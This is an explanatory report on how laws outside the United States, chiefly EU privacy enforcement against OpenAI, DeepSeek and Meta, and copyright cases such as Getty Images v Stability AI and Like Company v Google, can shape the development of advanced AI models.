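# How laws outside the United States can influence the development of advanced AI

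## How an AI model is made and how a country can reach a developer abroad

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and American law governs most of what they do. But they also copy text by people in other countries, run their models on chips from foreign factories and sell to customers almost everywhere. Each of these ties gives governments, courts and private claimants outside the United States some influence over how the models are built. The amount of influence depends on the stage of development and on how the company is connected to the country concerned.

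A legal lever is a rule or power that lets someone outside a company change what the company does at some stage of development. A connecting factor is a fact that brings the company under a country's law, such as a sale, an office or a user in that country.

### The stages of development

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, divides how such models are made into six stages, beginning with data and ending with monitoring after release. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

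Developers begin by gathering data. Software copies huge numbers of texts, pictures and recordings from the internet, and workers then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. A single copied web page can involve one country where the page is hosted, another where the developer stores the copy, and a third where the author or a person described on the page lives. Workers label some of the data by hand, and a developer that hires labellers through contractors abroad must also deal with the rules on such contracts.

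Training also needs chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Nearly all advanced chips go through Taiwan for packaging, in which a factory joins the processor to its memory and mounts both for use. The research group Epoch AI used this fact to trace the chips through customs records, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Most of them end up in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

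According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most companies at the frontier train and run their models on chips that belong to someone else. Epoch AI estimates that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These figures make it likely that most large training runs take place on American soil, although they do not show where any particular company trained its model. A foreign regulator who wanted to halt a large training run would therefore probably find both the developer and the owner of the chips outside its territory.

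Pre-training is the first stage of training and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The developer feeds the data through the model, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The result is a base model, a set of files that the developer can copy to a data centre in any country.

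Post-training then turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that people prefer, and reward correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. This stage needs less computing power and more labour than pre-training, and developers usually alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They also build a system around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. The distinction matters for the law because a company can add a stricter filter for one country fairly cheaply, but is very unlikely to repeat pre-training for one country.

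Before release, staff test what the model can do, including dangerous things such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company may also use the model internally, for instance for programming. All this can happen on computers in one country, without a customer or a product, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about it. A foreign government probably has the fewest ways to influence the developer at this stage.

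Once a model is released, whether closed or open-weight, it has users in many countries, and the company may earn money there. With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the company controls or rents, and users send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download and run them.

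After release, the developer collects feedback, watches for problems and updates the system, often by further fine-tuning, which avoids repeating pre-training. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use, which is one reason regulators stay interested after a launch. Monitoring also matters legally because the conversations a company collects from users abroad are new data about people abroad.

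### Territoriality and connecting factors

Law starts from the principle of territoriality, under which a country's law governs acts on its territory, whoever commits them. If an American company copies a novel onto a server in Virginia, American copyright law determines whether the copying was lawful, even if the novel is in Spanish. Spanish law applies if the server is in Madrid.

A country may make rules about conduct abroad, and many do, but its officials cannot search an office or seize a server in another country without that country's consent. American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a private claimant, but they generally refuse to collect a foreign government's fines. A foreign regulator therefore depends heavily on what the company has, or wants, in the regulator's own country.

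Five connecting factors matter most for AI developers:

- An act on the territory. A company that scrapes websites from a server in a country, trains in a data centre there or employs researchers there does something that the local law covers directly.
- A subsidiary. A local company gives the authorities someone to write to, and usually bank accounts and staff within their reach. It may have had no part in building the model.
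- Customers or data subjects. A data subject is a person whom a piece of personal data concerns. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, writes in *AI in EU Law* (2026) that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is a central concern for developers "operating in or targeting the EU market".
- A supplier. If a developer needs a component that only one country makes, that country can act on the seller and need not have any power over the buyer.
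- Harm. A person may suffer injury, or a computer network may suffer damage, in a country where the developer has never done business. Many legal systems treat the place of harm as a sufficient link for a claim, though it does little to help the claimant collect.

Laws based on market access stretch territoriality considerably. Their duties apply when a product is sold or made available in the country, but the conditions of sale can cover things that happened earlier and elsewhere. Countries have long regulated imported food and medicines this way, and can require information about how a foreign factory works before they let its products in. The EU AI Act takes the same approach to any provider (the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name) that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

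How much a foreign law changes AI development in the United States depends on which stage it regulates. If a country requires documentation of training data, a developer with one base model for the whole world must keep records for that model or stay out of the market. Once the records exist, they cover the model used everywhere else too. Lawyers call this kind of spillover the Brussels effect. But if a country restricts which pictures a chatbot may produce, the developer can comply by filtering pictures only for users there. A developer can also launch late in a strict market, or never. A law that applies only when a model is sold has little influence over a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

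Hacker discusses the open disputes over whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works in its training data and whether it is itself personal data. If it is either, the protected material moves with the model's weights, and a country where the company merely stores or offers the model may be able to apply its law to material the company collected elsewhere. Otherwise, the place of training matters much more.

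### Kinds of lever

Legislators can impose duties on every company of a certain description before anything has gone wrong. These duties can require tests, records or safety measures that no injured person would think of suing for. Their force varies. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), Prabhakar, R S and colleagues compare the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, and they warn against reading too much into a statute's existence, since it can create a duty but leave later rules to settle how it works. Voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a binding law and still carry no penalty, though a government can give it more force by making compliance a condition of selling to the state.

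Regulators' orders are narrower and often quicker. An authority investigates one company and orders it to do or stop something, sometimes provisionally while the investigation continues. In December 2025, for example, the Italian Competition Authority used competition law, which forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, to order Meta's American parent company and its Irish and Italian subsidiaries to suspend terms that shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp (*A576*, 2025). It did so because of the terms' effects in Italy. Italy closed its case in June 2026 because the EU's own case now covered Italian territory (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Meta*). A day later, the European Commission ordered Meta to let rivals back in free of charge within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court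 in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May.

Anyone who claims an injury, such as a photographer or a person whom a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime, can bring a private lawsuit without waiting for an official to act. But the claimant must pay for the case, find a court with power over the defendant and prove the claim with evidence that is mostly in the developer's files. Cases can also take years, and the model in dispute may be obsolete by the time of judgment. If the ruling settles a general question, the developer will still have to take account of it in later models.

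A country can influence a developer abroad by controlling the supply of inputs such as chips. Under an export control, a company needs a government licence to send certain goods abroad, and the government can refuse it. This can affect a developer that has broken no rule and has no presence in the country. Export controls are powerful where the goods have no substitute, but they are blunt because they change how much computing power a developer gets without directly affecting how carefully the developer uses it. Technical change may weaken them somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods for spreading training over several data centres, and for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Both reduce the need for a single large concentration of chips. However, distillation requires a stronger model to begin with, so it helps developers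 catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier.

International law requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from harming other states, a duty called due diligence. A country harmed by an American company's AI could argue that the United States had failed in this duty. The company is not a party to such a claim and is affected only if its own government responds with a law, an order or some pressure. International courts generally need the consent of both states to hear a case, so diplomats handle most of these claims.

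### Remedies, from questions to withdrawal

The mildest measure a regulator can take is to ask a company for information, either informally or through a formal request. A company can be fined for ignoring a formal request or answering it misleadingly. Though mild, a formal request can be important, because much of AI development is invisible from outside and every heavier measure depends on evidence. Some laws hardly go further than this. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, and has no penalties for private companies.

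Orders to change something, such as a privacy notice, a filter or a contract term, come next, followed by payments. Compensation goes to the injured person and is roughly proportional to the injury, whereas a fine goes to the state and often depends on the size of the company. Periodic penalties accumulate until the company obeys. In competition cases, the European Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it defies an interim order, which is up to $5 million a day for a company with yearly revenue of $36.5 billion. It can also impose a fine of up to 10% of a year's turnover.

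A court or regulator can go further and forbid the use of particular data or works. According to Hacker, removing one person's data or one author's book from a finished model is close to infeasible because training has spread the material through the weights. A developer ordered to delete it may therefore have to either retrain the model or block certain answers, which hides the material without removing it. Hacker proposes that people should generally be able to forbid the use of their personal data, with specific exceptions, but that developers should be allowed to keep using copyrighted works if they pay in proportion to the model's output.

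The most severe remedy in ordinary use is an order to withdraw a product from the market. The company loses its revenue in that country and residents lose the product, which may make a government slow to order the withdrawal of a service that millions of them use. A company with a closed model can comply by switching off access for users in that country while the model keeps running elsewhere. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

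## Personal data: Italy's case against OpenAI

The text that developers collect from the web contains a lot of information about people, including many who have never used a chatbot. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed what companies may do with such information since 2018. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to force ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but in 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

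### What the GDPR asks of a developer

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, even if that information is public. Collecting, storing and using personal data all count as processing, so a developer that copies large parts of the web is processing the data of a huge number of people.

The GDPR applies to companies with an establishment in the EU, meaning a lasting base with real activity. Under Article 3(2), it also applies to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, or that monitor their behaviour there. An American company with a chatbot is therefore usually covered because it has users in the EU.

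Before processing personal data, a company needs one of six legal bases, which include consent, a contract and "legitimate interest". A developer cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent, and it has contracts only with its customers. Developers therefore often rely on legitimate interest, but *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that lawyers have disputed whether it covers training.

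Legitimate interest involves a three-part test. The company first names a lawful and specific interest, such as building an assistant that answers questions. It must then show that it needs the personal data for this purpose and that no less intrusive method would work. Finally, it weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, with particular care where they are children. This weighing depends a good deal on what those people could reasonably expect. The company does the assessment itself, but a regulator can demand to see it and disagree with the result.

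People can object when a company relies on legitimate interest to process their personal data, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right is of little use to people who do not know that their data is being used for training, which is why regulators care so much about privacy notices. Objecting is also more effective before training, because removing data from a trained model is close to infeasible.

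A national authority can order a company to change how it processes personal data or to erase data, and it can restrict the processing temporarily or ban it. For the more serious infringements, it can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI counted 440 people in Italy whom the bug might have affected. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, learned of the bug from the press and began an investigation.

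On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order that provisionally stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The objections went well beyond the bug. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante Privacy's later decision in the case, recounts the authority's complaints that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about real people.

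OpenAI then suspended access from Italy, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising industry.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trained on their data;
- give people in Italy a way to object, and a way to have false information about them corrected or, failing that, erased;
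- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and choose consent or legitimate interest;
- ask users their age, and submit a plan for verifying it;
- run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content that the Garante had approved.

OpenAI chose legitimate interest. On 28 April it reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again. It had published a policy on training, shown users links to it before they registered, and added an age check based on the user's stated date of birth. Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. For example, OpenAI opened its form for objections and deletion requests to users across Europe, but it introduced stricter age verification, through a company called Yoti, only for users in Italy.

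OpenAI did not retrain its existing models as part of these changes. It told the Garante Privacy that it corrected false information about a person by further training where possible, and otherwise blocked the information from ChatGPT's answers. If someone asked for erasure, it said, it kept the data out of answers and filtered it from the training data of future models. It also said it could not exclude all personal information from training, because a model needs such information to learn how language works and to answer questions.

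The Garante learned much of this through two requests for information, in April and October 2023. OpenAI disclosed that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI had licensed the rest or made it in-house. The company answered both requests even though it had no office in Italy.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced the result on 20 December. Besides the fine, it ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign informing people of their rights over their data, using Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

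The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found five infringements. OpenAI had reported the March 2023 bug to the Irish authority but not to the Garante. It had not shown that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT. Its privacy notice was only in English, was hard to find and did not mention training. It had no way to check users' ages. It had also run its 2023 information campaign, mainly an interview and advertisements in two newspapers, without first agreeing it with the Garante.

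The Garante faulted OpenAI for identifying a legal basis for training too late. It did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, and sent that question to Ireland together with the problem of false statements about people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) correctly reported that OpenAI had trained on personal data without "first" identifying an adequate basis. OpenAI and its lawyers began writing their legitimate-interest assessment on 11 January 2023 and completed a draft on 24 February, almost three months after the launch.

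The two sides also disagreed about when the GDPR had begun to apply. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a research preview and argued that the GDPR applied only once Europeans had discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante replied that what counts is whether the company intended to offer the service to Europeans, and that releasing a free, easy-to-use service to the whole world showed this intention from the first day. It therefore dated the infringement to 30 November 2022, although it noted that the training had started well before then. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in the United States earlier still and maintained that the GDPR did not cover that work. On the Garante's approach, launching a product in Europe brought its training under European law. It would have been much harder to apply the GDPR to a developer that scraped the same websites but released nothing in Europe.

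### Why the court in Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 a single judge of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision on the first ground, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

The reasoning starts from how the GDPR divides work between national authorities. Normally each authority acts on its own territory. But if a company has its only or main EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on any processing that affects people in several countries. It consults the other authorities but makes the decision itself, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority may act against it. OpenAI was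 in this position when ChatGPT launched, and the judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024.

OpenAI had registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. Registration alone does not create an establishment, which requires real activity through stable arrangements. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment and so became its lead authority. Italy had opened its proceedings three weeks earlier and would impose the fine more than eight months later.

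The Garante argued that it had to transfer only the continuing infringements to the lead authority that had emerged while the case was pending, and could keep those that were already over. The GDPR has no explicit rule on this, so the judge turned to Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the EU's data protection authorities work together. The opinion is not binding, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide. In it, the Board wrote that when a company creates its main establishment during proceedings, any pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already taken a final decision.

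The Garante cited a passage in which the Board said the issue "mainly" concerned continuing infringements. The judge took "mainly" to mean that such cases are the most common, not the only ones. She added that if the power to decide depended on whether an infringement was over, a court would have to examine the infringement before it knew whether the right authority had acted, and several authorities might each end up with part of the same case.

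The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of the infringement should apply. This argument failed because only the facts had changed since then, not the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, sets out the exceptions the judge considered. A national authority can still act in purely local cases, take urgent provisional measures, or decide a case that the lead authority declines. None of these exceptions applied to the fine. The judge also observed that other European authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

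She did not examine the other nine grounds. As a result, no court has ruled in this case on whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training, whether its notices were adequate, or even whether the GDPR applied from the day of the launch.

Law professor Theodore Christakis and lawyer Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the judge was wrong to take the case from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. Ireland's power comes from OpenAI having an establishment there, and some of the conduct ended before OpenAI had one. Their argument is strongest for the failure to report the bug. The report was due on 23 March 2023, a day before the Irish subsidiary was created. The argument is weaker for training, because OpenAI still trains models and Ireland can examine what it does now.

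They also worry that other companies will copy the sequence of launching without an establishment, accepting whatever temporary orders follow, and then opening an office in a convenient country before anyone reaches a final decision. The risk seems real but limited, because a company must build a genuine presence, which puts staff and assets within a regulator's reach, and it cannot be sure of doing so before the fastest authority reaches a decision. The judgment is also only a first-instance ruling. The Garante Privacy has described the removal of the decision from its website as temporary, and in June 2026 PPC Land reported that an appeal to Italy's highest court was still possible.

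### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

An authority that does rule on training must also decide what to do about the finished model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board addressed this issue in Opinion 28/2024, at the Irish DPC's request.

The Board rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if someone using any means they are reasonably likely to try would be very unlikely to identify people from it or extract their data by asking it questions. Authorities must check each model, and the developer must have documents to support a claim that its model is anonymous.

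If a model still contains personal data and the developer trained it unlawfully, the breach may make later use of the model unlawful too. The Board left this to a case-by-case assessment. Another company that deploys the model should check, in reasonable depth, whether the developer broke the law. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous and its later use involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach does not affect it. This gives developers a reason to reduce how much their models memorise.

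The Board listed fines and temporary restrictions among the possible remedies. Authorities can also order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. Where that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if the measure is proportionate. Deleting a leading model would destroy a very large investment. It is hard to imagine an authority going that far over a late legal assessment like the one Italy found, and the Garante did not order OpenAI to delete anything. Such an order would also be hard to enforce against an American company that keeps its weights on American servers.

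### Similar cases against other developers

The Garante took similar action against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked the companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The ban was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), whereas OpenAI had negotiated and was back within a month. The ban applies to the companies' own service, so people in Italy can still run the model weights DeepSeek has published, without sending it any data.

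DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, and Christakis and Monga count about a dozen European authorities investigating it in parallel. If it opened a recognised office there before they reached final decisions, the Rome court's reasoning would require them to hand over their cases.

Meta already had its European headquarters in Dublin, so it dealt with the Irish DPC from the beginning. In June 2024, after intensive talks with the DPC, Meta paused a plan to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. During the pause, which lasted almost a year, Meta improved its notices and objection form and added steps to remove identifying details from the data. In August 2024, the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, whose users' public posts were being used to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop processing that data permanently, and the case ended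 a month later.

A German consumer association sought an injunction to stop Meta's training when it was about to resume, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025. On a preliminary examination, the court found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The judges thought that Meta had no equally effective and less intrusive way to reach its goal. They also considered that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. The court addressed the question that the judge in Rome left undecided, but only provisionally and for one company's plan. Meta could notify its own users, but a developer that scrapes the whole web has no such contact with most of the people in its data, so it might well do worse when a court weighs its interests against theirs.

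Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, went further than the Irish one. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' personal data, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. It doubted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest and criticised its notices, its complicated objection process and its use of children's data. At the end of August the ANPD let Meta resume after the company promised to notify users, simplify objections and leave out the data of people under 18 for the time being. Brazil's privacy law resembles the GDPR, and, as in Italy in 2023, the regulator acted quickly to stop the use of personal data and then negotiated conditions for resuming it.

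PPC Land reports that in May 2026 Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset. Canada's federal privacy act relies mainly on consent and has no general equivalent of legitimate interest, so a practice that European law allows on that basis can still be illegal in Canada. However, the federal commissioner can only recommend changes under that act, and getting a binding order requires going to court.

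### How much enforcement has achieved

Critics can point to a poor record of formal decisions. By March 2026, the Italian fine was the only final decision a European data protection authority had made about the launch of ChatGPT more than three years earlier, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article. By then, the fine no longer stood. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany had all opened investigations in 2023. Fines are also rare in GDPR cases generally. PPC Land cites European Data Protection Board figures showing that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to one.

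The Cross-Border Data Forum article overstates the effect of the temporary order of 2023. It credits the order with real changes to ChatGPT, including a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks, and says that none of this would have happened voluntarily. OpenAI told the Garante that users had been able to opt out since the launch, first through customer support and from February 2023 through an online form. It had also drafted its legal assessment and updated its privacy policy before the order, and it said it had been preparing its Irish subsidiary before the bug occurred.

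The order's clearest effect was to give people who do not use ChatGPT a way to object to training. OpenAI confirmed that they had none at first and that it created one after the Garante intervened. OpenAI also added the date-of-birth check after the order. It made these useful changes within a month, whereas the proceedings over the fine took more than two years and ended without result. The order worked because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. It gave people more information and some control, but there is little sign that it changed which models OpenAI trained or how capable they became.

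National authorities can still use this method after the Rome judgment, but with less freedom. If a company's lead authority is in another country, they can take urgent measures against the company on their own territory for up to three months.

### Ireland's role and the proposed amendments

Most of the large American developers now answer to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which prefers to settle problems before a product's launch. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary for the companies and separate from formal inquiries. Several companies, for example, had planned to train their models on what AI agents found in users' email and messages. The regulator announced on 4 December 2026, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), that these companies had promised not to. The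 DPC considers training on private communications a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people at the other end of a conversation are unlikely to know that an agent is reading it.

That restricts training data more than anything Italy obtained, and the DPC secured it before the training began. But it depends on promises by companies the DPC did not name, and other developers have no reasoned decision to study or challenge in court.

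The DPC's formal inquiries have moved more slowly. In September 2024 it opened one into whether Google had properly assessed the privacy risks of its language model PaLM 2, and in April 2025 it opened another into X's use of public posts to train Grok. A separate inquiry concerns sexualised images made with Grok. The December 2026 statement contained commitments and a warning of further action where necessary, but no decision on training. The DPC also has the files on OpenAI that Italy and other countries sent it. ADVANT Nctm presumes that the DPC will take up the Italian allegations, but the judgment set no deadline for this.

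The EU may change the rule at the centre of these cases. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed on their position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen explains that a new article in the GDPR would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, so they would not need consent. Since the article refers to the existing legal basis, companies would presumably still have to pass the three-part test. The member states also want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

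The privacy group noyb calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. The plan would remove much of developers' doubt about which legal basis they can use, and regulators would probably argue more about safeguards and objections instead. It is not yet law. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in the European Parliament were still far from agreement in October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate the final text with the member states.

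## Copyright: Getty Images v Stability AI and Like Company v Google

The web pages that developers collect also contain copyrighted articles, photographs, song lyrics and books. Copyright gives owners the exclusive right to copy their works and make them available to the public. A developer makes copies when it downloads a page, when it stores the cleaned text and when it loads that text for training, so it needs a licence or a legal exception.

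An American developer can avoid foreign copyright law more easily than foreign privacy law. Copyright is territorial, so a country's law does not normally cover training done elsewhere, even if the developer has users in that country. If a company trains its model in Virginia, American courts decide whether the copying was "fair use", weighing four factors case by case. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) notes that their rulings so far have differed. One court held that Anthropic could train on books it had obtained lawfully, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Another rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence in a suit brought by the publisher Thomson Reuters, and recognised that a market for licensing training data existed.

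Copyright owners who want to use another country's law must show that infringement happened there. They have tried to show that some of the training took place there, that the finished model is a copy of their works, or that the model's answers copy them. The argument about answers has worked best so far, but it has the least effect on how developers train their models.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

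Getty Images licenses photographs, including those in its iStock library. In 2023 it sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had used millions of its photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images. Stability AI is based in London, so the High Court clearly had jurisdiction over it, but this did not help Getty's claim about training because British copyright law depends on where the copying happened, not where the company is based.

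Getty had to prove that somebody had copied its photographs in the UK during training. By the trial it accepted that it had no evidence of this, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty abandoned its claims about training and about the images the model produced, which also ended its claim about the copying of its database. Usually only a developer and its cloud provider know where a training run took place, so other copyright owners are likely to have the same difficulty proving where copying occurred.

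The remaining argument was about imports. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person can infringe copyright without copying anything, by importing or dealing in an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Lawyers call this secondary infringement, and the typical case is a trader who imports pirated books or records. Since the pirates often work abroad, the Act treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

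Getty applied this test to Stable Diffusion, arguing that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability AI had done the work in the UK (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). Getty therefore considered the weights an infringing copy, which Stability AI imported by letting people in the UK download them. If the court had agreed, British copyright law would in effect have covered every imported model, wherever its developer had trained it.

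Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" need not be a physical object, so weights in a downloaded file could in principle count as one. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy. Training on Getty's photographs had adjusted the weights without storing the photographs in them. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes her conclusion that a model is not an infringing copy if it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" and never has done.

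The wording of the Act gives Getty's reading some support, since the hypothetical test concerns how someone made the article and does not mention its contents. But that reading would lead to odd results. If a consultant abroad unlawfully photocopied a textbook, learned from it and wrote an original report, a broad version of Getty's argument could make the report an infringing copy of the textbook as soon as it arrived in Britain. The judge's reading avoids this, but it leaves photographers with no British remedy for copying abroad that would probably have needed a licence in Britain.

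The reasoning in Getty would not protect a developer if a copyright owner could show that the model's weights contained a particular photograph. An English court held in 2004 that a computer's memory chip was an infringing copy while it briefly held part of a copied video game.

Getty did win on a smaller point. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with an iStock watermark, and the judge found that this infringed Getty's trade marks. It made no difference where the training had taken place, because users received the watermarked pictures in Britain. A developer can deal with this problem by filtering the output or removing watermarked pictures from its next model's training data.

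In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally, Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade publication Press Gazette. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on the trade marks. Her order also recorded that Getty had withdrawn its training claim and that the court had not decided it, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. It is therefore still undecided whether a company may train a commercial model on copyrighted photographs inside the UK. Hogan Lovells still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

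According to New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash*, training abroad may for now protect a developer from liability in Britain if its model stores no copies. This gives companies a reason to train outside Britain and gives British copyright owners little in return.

### The EU's text and data mining exception

The location of training matters less in the EU, because European law allows much of the copying. A 2019 directive requires member states to permit text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 contains an exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that do scientific research, and Article 4 contains another that anyone can use, including commercial companies.

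The two main conditions of Article 4 are that the developer has lawful access to the works and that the owner has not reserved the right to mine them. For material on the open web, the owner must make this reservation, or opt-out, in a machine-readable form. The usual method is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated programs should not access. The developer may keep its copies for as long as the mining requires.

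The opt-out puts the burden on the copyright owner, since someone who does nothing has in effect allowed the mining. It also works better for website operators than for individual authors. A photographer can control the robots.txt file on her own site but not on other sites that show her pictures. Opting out today also does not undo any training that a developer did on her pictures last year.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) nevertheless defends the opt-out as a workable compromise, under which developers do not have to negotiate a licence for every item but owners can still refuse. He thinks an exception without any opt-out would produce more economic growth, but he says easier access to data also leaves less for the people who own it. He also wants clear criteria for a valid opt-out. At present a developer may not know whether it has to respect a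 sentence in a website's terms of use.

A more basic dispute has also arisen over whether Article 4 covers generative AI at all. Legislators wrote it several years before ChatGPT, and a program that finds correlations in medical articles does not compete with those articles the way a chatbot can compete with a newspaper. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, has insisted that the exception covers AI training, according to the think tank CEPA. The European Parliament has been exploring whether to make developers pay for licences instead.

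### Like Company v Google: the training questions

The dispute over the exception has reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian business that earns advertising revenue from its news websites, sued Google's Irish subsidiary in Budapest. It claimed that Google had used its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini (originally Bard) and reproduced the articles in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024.

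Like Company relied on a right related to copyright rather than on ordinary copyright. The 2019 directive gave this right to press publishers in the EU, and it covers the "online use" of their publications by internet services. The Hungarian court suspended the case and sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. The opinion does not bind the judges (CJEU press release, *Abogado General Szpunar*, 2026), but they often follow such opinions. They have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment.

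Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because they were hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an online use of a press publication. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had also called the facts behind the reference murky and urged the Court to be cautious. Both Getty and Like Company ran into trouble partly because they could not show what had happened during training.

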